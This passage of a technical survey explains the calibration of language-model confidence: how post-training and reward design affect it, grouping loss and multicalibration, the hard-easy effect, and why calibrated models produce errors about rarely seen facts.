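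Outsiders can't make such before-and-after comparisons for the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. Kale's figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied widely between trivia, mathematics and logic puzzles, so a single calibration figure for a 2026 model is of little use unless it is reported with the kind of question and the way of asking.

### Repairing the damage with supervised training

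If log loss produces calibration and rewards spoil it, more training with log loss might restore it. Xie, Liu and Yao tested this on Qwen3-4B, an open model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained three copies on the same data from seven benchmarks. The first copy went through *supervised training*, which applies log loss to example answers. The second went through GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that compares several sampled answers to the same question. The third went through DPO.

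For tasks with a fixed list of labels, the confidence score was the probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia, it was a variant of P(True) with "Yes" and "No" as the possible replies. The figures are averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After supervised training | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
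| After more reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Supervised training cut the ECE by almost four-fifths and improved the AUROC on all seven benchmarks. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function could have cut the ECE as much, but it could not have improved the AUROC.

On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, even the least confident tenth of the answers had an average score of 0.94 before supervised training, and 55% of them were right. Each of the other nine tenths had an average score that rounded to 1.000, although their accuracies ranged from 65% to nearly 100%. After training, the least confident tenth averaged 0.61 and was 58% accurate, while the most confident tenth averaged 0.99 and was 99% accurate.

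The evidence against reinforcement learning is weaker. Xie, Liu and Yao state that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but the ECE fell slightly under both. They attribute this to higher accuracy. With most scores close to 1, the ECE is roughly the error rate. Higher accuracy accounts for the change under GRPO, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and the ECE fell by 2.8, but for only part of the change under DPO. Since the model had gone through reinforcement learning before the experiment, the results show that more of it failed to repair an overconfident model, but not what it does to a well-calibrated one.

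After GRPO, confidence scores also moved to both extremes. On trivia questions without source documents, each of the four least confident tenths of answers had an average score of 0.000, yet 14% to 30% of the answers in each were right. Each of the four most confident tenths averaged 1.000, and 79% to 96% of the answers in each were right.

Supervised training succeeded because it closely matched the test. The training data included answers paired with the question of whether each was correct and the right reply, "Yes" or "No", so log loss acted directly on the probabilities that later served as confidence scores. The test questions also came from the same benchmarks as the training data. Supervised training on other material might therefore not help nearly as much.

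Training can also lower a model's accuracy. When Xie, Liu and Yao trained a model on the solutions supplied with GSM8K, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on correct solutions the model had written itself raised its accuracy to 94.6%.

### Paying for honest confidence

Reinforcement learning can also reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model write an answer and a confidence score c, and gave it the reward

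R = y − (c − y)²,

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term pays for correctness and the second is a Brier penalty. A correct answer earns 2c − c² and a wrong one earns −c².

Suppose the answer has a probability q of being correct. The expected Brier penalty is (c − q)² + q(1 − q), as for any confidence score, so the expected reward is

q − (c − q)² − q(1 − q) = q² − (c − q)².

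The average reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals q, the chance that the answer is right. If q is 0.7, the average reward is 0.49 for a stated confidence of 0.7, 0.40 for 1.0 and 0.45 for 0.5. When c = q, the average reward is q², which grows with q, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

Both terms are necessary. Under the Brier penalty alone, a model that has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence would lose 0.21 on average. It would lose nothing if it instead gave an answer certain to be wrong and stated a confidence of 0.

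Replacing the Brier penalty with log loss brings the same problem back, because log loss has no upper limit. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate mistake. Any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right would also earn less than a deliberate mistake. Damani and colleagues show that other proper scoring rules also work if their penalties are bounded and the reward for correctness is large enough.

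They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that some answers would be uncertain. The last two columns are averages over six question sets not used in training.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
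|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a separate classifier for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Reward for correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model was badly calibrated here. This is consistent with the results on semantic calibration, which concern how often a base model gives each answer. Pretraining evidently doesn't teach the model to write a number that matches those frequencies.

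After training for correctness alone, the model had an ECE and a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA, both equal to its error rate, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model that gave every answer 100% confidence would get exactly these figures. The ECE on HotpotQA still fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model made fewer mistakes. On the other question sets, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

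The combined reward nearly eliminated the ECE on HotpotQA, with accuracy about one point lower. Discrimination also improved, from chance to an AUROC of 0.69, but most of the fall in Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, could have come from learning the average accuracy. A model that stated that average, 62%, for every answer would have a Brier score of about 0.235, so only the remaining 0.025 or so required telling right answers from wrong ones.

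This may explain why Wang, Luo and colleagues saw the ECE fall without any rise in AUROC under a partly similar reward.

Other methods sometimes discriminated better than the combined reward. On HotpotQA, the average probability of the answer's tokens had an AUROC of 0.72 but an ECE of 0.36. In a separate experiment on maths, the combined reward and the separate classifier both reached an ECE of 0.10, but the classifier had the higher AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. The classifier is a full copy of the 7-billion-parameter model, so it roughly doubles what an operator has to run. The combined reward's clearest advantage was on unfamiliar question sets, though its ECE there was still 0.21, which is far from good.

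The model also wrote a short analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Without this analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.03, and its responses were less than half as long. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same analysis lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Even after training, a model's confidence in different answers to the same question can be inconsistent. Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to each question, averaged the model's confidence in each distinct answer, and added up the averages. Only one answer could be right, so the total should not have exceeded 1. It stayed close to 1 on HotpotQA but often exceeded 1 on other question sets, so the model sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

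### The same reward on another model

Guo, Gu and colleagues used the same reward on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a post-trained model, and tested it on 500 questions from each of five sets.

| Question set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | ECE before | ECE after | Average confidence when right, after | Average confidence when wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 35.7% | 35.6% | 0.459 | 0.085 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
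| MuSiQue | 12.1% | 14.4% | 0.543 | 0.089 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 22.4% | 28.0% | 0.407 | 0.164 | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Natural Questions | 46.5% | 48.2% | 0.367 | 0.033 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| TriviaQA | 63.9% | 68.4% | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

On HotpotQA, the ECE fell by more than four-fifths with training while accuracy stayed the same. The share of wrong answers to which the model gave more than 0.5 confidence fell from 92% to 4%. Calibration improved much less on TriviaQA because the model overcorrected. Its average confidence there works out at about 48%, some 20 points below its accuracy.

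Discrimination probably improved as well. Before training, average confidence over all five sets was 0.09 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Afterwards, the gap ranged from 0.15 to 0.36 across the individual sets. Stretching the scores can widen the gap without changing their order, so a wider gap is weaker evidence than a higher AUROC. But the correlation between the model's confidence and its accuracy over repeated attempts at each question also rose, from 0.18 to 0.52. Some of that rise may reflect better recognition of hard questions rather than of wrong answers.

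The best-calibrated dataset again did not have the best separation. Natural Questions had the lowest ECE but also the smallest gap in confidence, while 2WikiMultihopQA had the largest gap but the second-highest ECE.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also tried supervised training, which did worse than reinforcement learning in their study. On 2WikiMultihopQA, a model that learned from examples to write confidence numbers had an ECE of 0.226, compared with 0.036 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The supervised model's accuracy also fell, from 24.5% to 21.1%.

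This looks like the opposite of what happened with Qwen3-4B, but the confidence scores were of a different kind. Log loss calibrates the probabilities of tokens, and Xie, Liu and Yao read their scores from those probabilities. Here the score was the number the model wrote, and the software always picked the most probable token. If similar examples call for "0.95" 40% of the time and "0.05" 60% of the time, a model with perfectly calibrated token probabilities will write "0.05" every time, although the average is 0.41. This may be why the supervised model did poorly. Calibration depends more on whether training applies a proper scoring rule to the score people will use than on whether the training is supervised or based on rewards.

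The exact figures may be unreliable. They come from single training runs, and the ECE after training on 2WikiMultihopQA is 0.036 in one of the paper's comparisons but 0.164 in another.

The paper's other method teaches the model to write a special marker when it is uncertain during its reasoning. A correct answer earns 5 without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earns −2 without it and 0 with it. If an answer has probability q of being right, the expected reward is 7q − 2 without the marker and 3.5q with it. The model should therefore write the marker whenever q is below 4/7, or about 57%.

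Training raised the share of wrong answers that the model flagged with a marker from about 46% to 82%, averaged over the question sets. It also raised the share of correct answers flagged, from about 3% to 36%. If flagged answers are given a low confidence score and the rest a high one, the AUROC was about 0.71 before training and 0.73 afterwards. The comparison is rough, partly because the untrained model gave no final answer in 41% of its responses, but the figures suggest that training mostly made the model more likely to flag answers in general and did little to improve its choice of which ones to flag.

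## Errors hidden by averaging over different kinds of question

Suppose a model answers 500 questions about history and 500 about medicine, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.80. It gets 95% of the history questions and 65% of the medical questions right. That makes 475 + 325 = 800 correct answers out of 1,000, so the scores are calibrated over the full set and the ECE is 0. Yet the model is underconfident by 15 points in history and overconfident by 15 points in medicine. Someone who asks it only medical questions will get a wrong answer 35% of the time, although the confidence scores imply 20%.

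Recalibrating all the scores together can't fix this, because the score is 0.80 in both subjects. Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, suggest a more realistic pair of subjects: the capitals of US states, and citations for theorems in an advanced branch of mathematics. A language model could be calibrated overall while being too cautious about the capitals and far too sure of the citations.

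### Grouping loss

The *grouping loss* is the error left in a calibrated score because answers with the same score have different true chances of being correct. Let s be an answer's score, c the accuracy of all answers with that score, and q the answer's own chance of being correct. The Brier score then splits into three averages over all answers:

Brier = average of (s − c)² + average of (c − q)² + average of q(1 − q).

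The average of (s − c)² is the reliability error from Murphy's decomposition. The average of (c − q)² is the grouping loss, the variance of the true chances among answers that share a score. The average of q(1 − q) is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even if every score equalled the true chance. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond Calibration: Estimating the Grouping Loss of Modern Neural Networks*, explain that every strictly proper scoring rule has a decomposition of this kind.

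In the example, the reliability error is 0. The grouping loss is 0.5 × (0.95 − 0.80)² + 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.80)² = 0.0225, and the irreducible loss is 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.1375. The three terms sum to 0.16, the model's Brier score.

An estimator that gave history answers 0.95 and medical answers 0.65 would have no grouping loss and a Brier score of 0.1375. Its resolution would be 0.0225 instead of 0, and its AUROC 0.73 instead of 0.5. So a score's grouping loss is also the amount of resolution it could still gain.

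These figures are correct only if every history answer has a 95% chance of being right and every medical answer a 65% chance. If some medical questions are harder than others, the grouping loss rises above 0.0225 and the irreducible loss falls by the same amount. Detommaso and colleagues point out that a particular answer to a particular question may just be right or wrong. In that case, q is either 1 or 0 and the whole 0.16 is grouping loss. The grouping loss therefore depends on which differences between answers we take into account.

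### Hard questions and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in eleven models from 2024 and 2025. The models answered six sets of questions and stated their confidence as a number. Their confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy 79%.

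The results for the separate sets, averaged here over the eleven models, differ widely:

| Question set | Accuracy | Confidence | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles from a law school admission test | 59% | 84% | +25 |
| Judging supplied answers, about half of them false | 52% | 69% | +17 |
| BoolQ, true-or-false questions | 82% | 92% | +10 |
| Life expectancy | 53% | 61% | +7 |
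| SciQ, science questions | 96% | 91% | −5 |
| Reading comprehension from a college admission test | 94% | 82% | −12 |

If each set counts equally, the average confidence is 80% and the average accuracy 73%. Both are lower than the paper's headline figures, so the overall gap depends on how one weights the sets.

A set can also be hard for one model and easy for another. Four models solved at least 95% of the logic puzzles, while the other seven solved between 29% and 45%. Those seven were all overconfident by at least 26 percentage points, but o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, was underconfident, solving 97% with an average confidence of 82%. The comparison uses 86 of the original 230 puzzles because Michael and colleagues kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form.

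Test sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built the life-expectancy questions to vary difficulty alone. A question might describe an American man aged 25. The model guesses his age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability, q, for a person of that sex and age. It is the sum, over the ages in the range, of the chance of surviving to each age multiplied by the chance of dying at it.

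With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. These errors are in opposite directions, so they partly cancel in the overall gap of 7 points.

Michael and colleagues' main explanation is regression to the mean. Confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, so it changes less than accuracy does when questions get harder. Suppose a model's accuracy averages m, and its confidence follows only a fraction b of each question's distance from that average:

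confidence = m + b(q − m).

The confidence then exceeds the chance of success q by (1 − b)(m − q), so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. With m = 0.80 and b = 0.5, a question with a 95% chance of success gets a confidence of 0.875, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.55.

On this account, the hard-easy effect can occur without any general tendency to overstate confidence, even in perfectly calibrated scores such as those in the history and medicine example, where b is 0. Calibration is defined over answers with the same score, but the hard-easy effect appears when questions are grouped by difficulty, so a calibrated score will show the effect unless it fully reflects how hard each question is. Regression to the mean doesn't explain why confidence was also too high on average. Michael and colleagues suggest that models may lack relevant knowledge without any signal that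 it is missing.

The effect was much weaker in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. For each model, Michael and colleagues measured how quickly overconfidence grew with the difficulty of the life-expectancy questions. A slope of 1 means that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty, and a slope of 0 means that it responds fully. The five reasoning models averaged 0.17, while the six chat models averaged 0.73. Claude Haiku 3, one of the chat models, had a slope of almost exactly 1.

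Some reasoning models may have done well by recalling the life tables. A judging model found strong signs of recall in about 71% of the responses from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It found almost none in the responses from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4, yet their slopes were still only 0.18 and 0.33.

### Searching for hidden groups

Most questions have no life table to supply the true chance of success, and nobody knows in advance which kinds of question a model is too sure about. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use a *decision tree* to search for them. This is a program that repeatedly splits data in two, each time choosing the feature and cut-off that best separate the outcomes. The method has four steps:

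1. Put the answers into bins by confidence score, and divide each bin into two halves at random.
2. On one half, fit a tree that uses the model's internal activations to split the bin into regions with different shares of correct answers.
3. On the other half, measure the accuracy in each region.
4. Compute how much the regions' accuracies vary around the accuracy of the whole bin.

The result needs two corrections. The measured accuracies of small regions differ by chance even if their true accuracies are the same. For example, two regions of 30 answers, each with a true accuracy of 80%, would have an apparent grouping loss of about 0.003 on average. Binning also groups slightly different scores, which adds variation that the original scores didn't have. After both corrections, the estimate is a lower bound because it misses differences within a region.

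Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on unusual pictures, such as paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects. Most had substantial grouping loss, and recalibration did not remove it. They had little or none on ordinary photographs. A text classifier also had grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on, but the researchers found no evidence of it on familiar topics. Good calibration on familiar material may therefore be weak evidence of how a model's errors are spread over new material.

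Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) applied the method to language models in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*. In one test, they asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and scored each answer by its consistency with other sampled answers. The overall reliability curve was close to the diagonal. When they split the results by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for Indians and Chinese people. It was also worse for people with fewer links to their Wikipedia pages.

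They then used a tree to divide the questions into eight groups and fitted a separate isotonic regression to each. The effect was largest for Mistral-7B's stated confidence on questions about who composed a piece of music. The figures below are half those in the paper because its Brier score counts each error twice.

| Scores | Brier score | Grouping loss (lower bound) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.642 | 0.048 |
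| One isotonic regression for all questions | 0.171 | 0.046 |
| One isotonic regression per group | 0.133 | 0.004 |

Ordinary recalibration greatly improved the Brier score but barely reduced the grouping loss. Recalibrating each group separately improved the Brier score further in all 17 of Chen and colleagues' comparisons, but usually by less than in this example. The median improvement over ordinary recalibration was about 4%. The grouping loss nearly disappeared, but this is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers used the same kind of tree to define the groups and to measure the remaining loss. The method had no advantage on open-ended questions, such as why the sky is blue.

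*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) tested ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven clinical specialties and measured their uncertainty using semantic entropy. Accuracy varied widely across specialties. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, answered 93% of the clinical psychology questions correctly but only 31% of those in speech-language pathology.

The best-calibrated model also varied by specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the lowest calibration errors in about half of the specialties. In paediatrics it was the most accurate model, at 89%, but Llama-3.1-70B, at 85%, was better calibrated. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-70B, which had extra training on medical text, was the most accurate model on questions about procedures and operations, but it had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. A hospital that chose a model by its overall figures could therefore pick the wrong one for a particular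 department.

However, the rankings within specialties are uncertain. Six of the specialties had only 145 questions each, and with so few, a perfectly calibrated score spread evenly over ten bins would have an ECE of about 0.08 by chance. The difference in paediatrics was only borderline significant. Testoni and Calixto also compared the scores without recalibrating them, so a correction fitted to each model and specialty might remove some of the differences.

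### Calibrating many groups at once

Fitting a separate correction to each group works if every question belongs to exactly one group. But a question can be about medicine, concern a rare disease and require a calculation, and the corrections for those three groups may disagree.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stricter standard, called *multicalibration*, that allows groups to overlap. A score is multicalibrated for a chosen collection of groups if it is approximately calibrated within every one of them:

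P(correct | score = p and the answer is in group g) ≈ p, for every score p and every group g.

Multicalibration was motivated by fairness. A lender's model could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matched the community's average repayment rate, the model would be calibrated for the community but would still harm the members who were likely to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection, so it rules this out if one of those groups consists of the members likely to repay.

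The method for achieving it is a loop. In the version that Detommaso and colleagues describe for language models, it works as follows:

1. Round all scores to a grid, such as 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1.
2. For each combination of a group and a score, take the graded answers that have both and compute the gap between their accuracy and their score.
3. Square each gap and multiply it by the share of all answers involved. Find the combination with the largest result.
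4. Move the scores of those answers to their actual accuracy and round again.
5. Repeat until the error in every group is below a chosen tolerance.

Suppose half of the history questions and half of the medical questions in the earlier example are about obscure topics, and the collection of groups is "all questions", "medicine" and "obscure". There are then four kinds of question, with 250 answers each:

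| Kind of question | Accuracy | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History, well known | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| History, obscure | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Medicine, well known | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Medicine, obscure | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Round 1 lowers all medical scores to 0.65. Only the history answers are still at 0.80, and 95% of them are right, so round 2 raises their scores. Answers to obscure questions with a score of 0.65 are right only half the time, so round 3 lowers their scores to 0.50. Only the answers to well-known medical questions are still at 0.65, which is too low for them, so round 4 raises their scores to 0.80. The largest remaining gap is 3 points, on obscure history questions, and the loop stops if that is within the tolerance.

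Each round lowers the Brier score on the graded answers, which falls here from 0.16 to 0.126 over the four rounds. Since the Brier score can't fall below 0, the loop must eventually stop. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that multicalibration loses almost no accuracy, and that any substantial change it makes to the original scores is an improvement.

Questions to a language model aren't labelled by group, so Detommaso and colleagues created groups by clustering questions with similar meanings or by asking the language model yes-or-no questions about each one, such as whether it requires high-school knowledge. They tested four open models, using P(True) as the raw score. The table shows results for MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The error within subjects is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged here over 16 subjects.

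| Method | Uses groups | Error within subjects | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | No | 0.091 | 0.305 |
| Basic loop | Yes | 0.041 | 0.252 |
| Histogram binning | No | 0.032 | 0.230 |
| A form of Platt scaling | No | 0.027 | 0.228 |
| Improved loop | Yes | 0.023 | 0.225 |

The basic loop did worse than either of the simpler methods that ignore groups. It overfitted because some combinations of group and score contained very few answers, so their measured accuracy was partly luck. The improved loop corrects larger sets, such as all answers in a group with scores up to 0.6, and adjusts their scores with a curve instead of a fixed shift. It also stops when the set it selects is too small or when the Brier score on separate answers stops falling.

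With these changes, the loop had a lower error than Platt scaling in all 16 subjects, but most of the differences were small. Detommaso and colleagues describe the improvements over existing methods as substantial, which is true only relative to the uncorrected scores or in a few subjects. Recalibrating by any method gave most of the benefit. The remaining error of 0.023 corresponds to a typical gap of about 15 points within a subject, although part of that is noise from small samples.

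### How far the groups can go

The loop can only correct confidence on groups of answers that someone can recognize from the question and the answer, without knowing whether the answer is right. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with weather forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and it rains on eight. The forecast was much too high on the two dry days, but nobody could have picked out those days in advance. Similarly, any confidence above 0 is too high for a model's wrong answers, but multicalibration can't correct this error unless those answers belong to a group that can be identified in advance.

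Each group also needs roughly 1,000 graded answers for ten different scores, as many as histogram binning needs for all questions together. If a topic makes up 1% of all questions, getting 1,000 answers on it takes about 100,000 randomly chosen answers. Collecting answers on that topic deliberately would take fewer, but someone would have to know that the topic mattered.

In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound, the number of graded answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, provided the added groups are the same size. But halving the size of the smallest group multiplies the bound by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. Computation can be a bigger obstacle, because the loop has to search for a miscalibrated group in every round, which can become impractical for very large collections of groups.

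The guarantee also covers only questions that resemble those used for fitting. Detommaso and colleagues warn that it doesn't hold for questions written to mislead the system. It can also fail for questions in another language if all the graded answers were in English.

Using smaller and smaller groups generally cannot give every answer its own correct probability, because a group that contains a single question and answer has only one grade, right or wrong, and a new question has none. Detommaso and colleagues note that learning the probability for every case would generally require seeing every possible question and answer beforehand. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also regard guarantees for individual cases as impossible in general.

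## Why a calibrated model invents facts it has rarely seen

A language model that has never read a person's birthday can't work it out, because nothing else in its training text makes one date more likely than another. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, call such facts *arbitrary*. Their main example is what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday, and where. Systematic facts, such as 572 < 120,523, are different because a model can get them right by learning a rule.

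*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, proves that, under certain assumptions, a model that is calibrated in a particular sense must generate false statements about arbitrary facts at a predictable rate, even if its training text contains no errors. To "hallucinate" means to generate plausible falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, which they wrote with two others, extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". The four researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, to give Kalai's birthday if it knew the date. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

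### Estimating how much the model has not read

The predicted rate depends on how often birthdays come up that were not in the training data. Nobody can count missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The *Good-Turing estimate* is the share of observations that occur exactly once.

Suppose the training text mentions birthdays 1,000 times, and 200 people appear in only one of these mentions. If we set aside one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't include that person. Comparing the next mention with the first 1,000 is almost the same as comparing the set-aside mention with the other 999, so the chance that the next mention is about someone new is also about 20%.

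Let p be the probability that a random mention is about a given person, and let N be the number of mentions. That person adds p(1 − p)^(N−1) to the expected share of mentions that are about someone mentioned only once, and p(1 − p)^N to the expected probability that the next mention is about someone new. These terms differ by a factor of 1 − p, so they are nearly equal when p is small, and both are close to 0 when p is large. With a million independent mentions, there is a 99% chance that the share is within about 0.6 percentage points of the probability that the next mention is about someone new.

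*Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls this share the *singleton rate*. It concludes that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The rate is a share of mentions, so if a text mentions Einstein's birthday five times, Marie Curie's three times and two other people's once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although half of the people appear only once. The predicted error rate likewise assumes that each person is asked about in proportion to how often they are mentioned. The model may remember every birthday it saw once, but those birthdays still help predict its errors because they indicate how many others the text left out.

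### From matching the text to making errors

A small invented world shows why unseen facts lead to errors. It has 1,000 people, who come up equally often, and every possible text pairs a person with one of 365 dates. Each person has one correct date, so 1,000 texts are true and 364,000 are false. The training text covers 800 of the people.

A model that imitates this text gives each of the 800 true texts in its training data a probability of 1/1,000. It gives the remaining 20% to texts about the other 200 people, because people outside the training data come up that often. The training data doesn't include their birthdays, so the model spreads the 20% evenly over all 365 possible dates for each person, and each of those texts gets a probability of 1/365,000. Only one of the 365 dates is correct for each person, so the model generates a false text 0.2 × 364/365 = 19.9% of the time.

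*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves a general version by comparing two tasks, generating valid text and judging whether a given text is valid:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the probability that a text generated by the model is an error.
- V is the set of valid texts and E is the set of plausible errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each.
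- err_iiv is the model's error rate on an "Is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts are valid ones that come up as often as in real text, and the other half are random members of E. The model counts as judging a text valid if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|.
- δ is a measure of miscalibration. Take all texts that the model gives a probability above 1/|E|, and find their share of the model's output and their share of real text. δ is the absolute difference between the two shares.

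In the small world, the threshold 1/|E| is 1/364,000. The imitating model accepts the 800 texts it has seen and rejects everything else, since it gives every other text a probability of at most 1/365,000, just below the threshold. It wrongly rejects the true texts about the other 200 people, which are 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.10. The accepted texts make up 80% of the model's output and 80% of real text, so δ is 0. The bound is 0.20 − 0.003 = 0.197, just under the actual error rate of 0.199.

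The proof treats the two kinds of mistake on the test separately:

1. Some errors may lie above the threshold. Each one adds 1/(2|E|) to err_iiv, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
2. Some valid texts may lie at or below the threshold. If they make up a share b of real text, they add b/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, texts at or below the threshold must make up at least b − δ of the model's output. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of this, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least b − δ − |V|/|E|, consists of errors.

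Adding the two parts gives the bound. It holds for every model, even one that makes no errors, because δ can be large. The table compares four models in the small world.

| Model | err | err_iiv | δ | Bound on err |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitates the training text | 0.199 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.197 |
| Generates only the 800 texts it has seen | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.003 |
| Replaces guesses with "I don't know" | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.003 |
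| Generates every text equally often | 0.997 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.997 |

The second model never errs, but it gives a probability of 0 to a fifth of real text, so its log loss is infinite. Pretraining works against such a model because δ, like other easily corrected miscalibration, raises the log loss. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* shows that δ equals the slope of the loss as all the probabilities above the threshold scale up or down together.

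For questions about arbitrary facts, the paper combines the bound with the Good-Turing estimate. With 99% probability,

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and m is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The 2 counts the valid replies, which are the right answer and "I don't know". For birthdays, m is 364. If the singleton rate is 20% and δ is 0, the guaranteed error rate is about 18% with 100 million examples and 8% with one million, while with 10,000 there is no guarantee at all. The figure of 20% therefore applies only to very large training sets. The floor can't be much higher either, because the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about equal to the singleton rate.

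### Calibrated texts and calibrated answers

In these theorems, calibration concerns how often a model generates each text. Kalai and Vempala call a model calibrated if the statements it generates with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. For example, statements that each make up a millionth of the model's output should, on average, each make up a millionth of real text. A δ of 0 is a weaker condition because it concerns only one threshold. The last model in the table meets both conditions, although nearly everything it generates is false.

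Confidence scores are calibrated when they match how often the answers are correct. Suppose someone asks the imitating model for all 1,000 birthdays. It gives 800 correct dates with a confidence of 1 and guesses the other 200 with a confidence of 1/365 each. About one guess in 365 is right, so the scores are calibrated. They also separate right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC close to 1. The model still gets about 20% of the birthdays wrong because it has no way to predict the other 200 dates, but anyone who sees the scores can recognize the guesses and discard them.

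The theorem in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* therefore does not imply that better-calibrated confidence scores cause more errors, though the title is easy to misread that way. Recalibration, for instance, changes the scores but not the answers.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* objects that stating numerical confidence in a reply can produce unnatural sentences, such as "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." The objection is fair, but software can use a confidence score without displaying it. Comparing several sampled answers may also reveal a guess, as DeepSeek-V3's three different dates for Kalai's birthday suggest, unless the model repeats the same wrong date each time.

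There is fairly little evidence that real base models are calibrated over texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* cites OpenAI's good calibration results for GPT-4 before post-training, but those are for multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to choose a letter from A to D. Kalai and Vempala note that this differs from the calibration in their theorem, which they say is computationally intractable to measure for many models. δ is easier to estimate, by comparing samples of training text with samples of the model's output, although someone would first have to decide how many plausible errors there are.

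### Ways out of the theorem

Both papers reject the conclusion that language models must always hallucinate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* gives the example of a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, does sums with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This system never makes an error, but it imitates its training text poorly.

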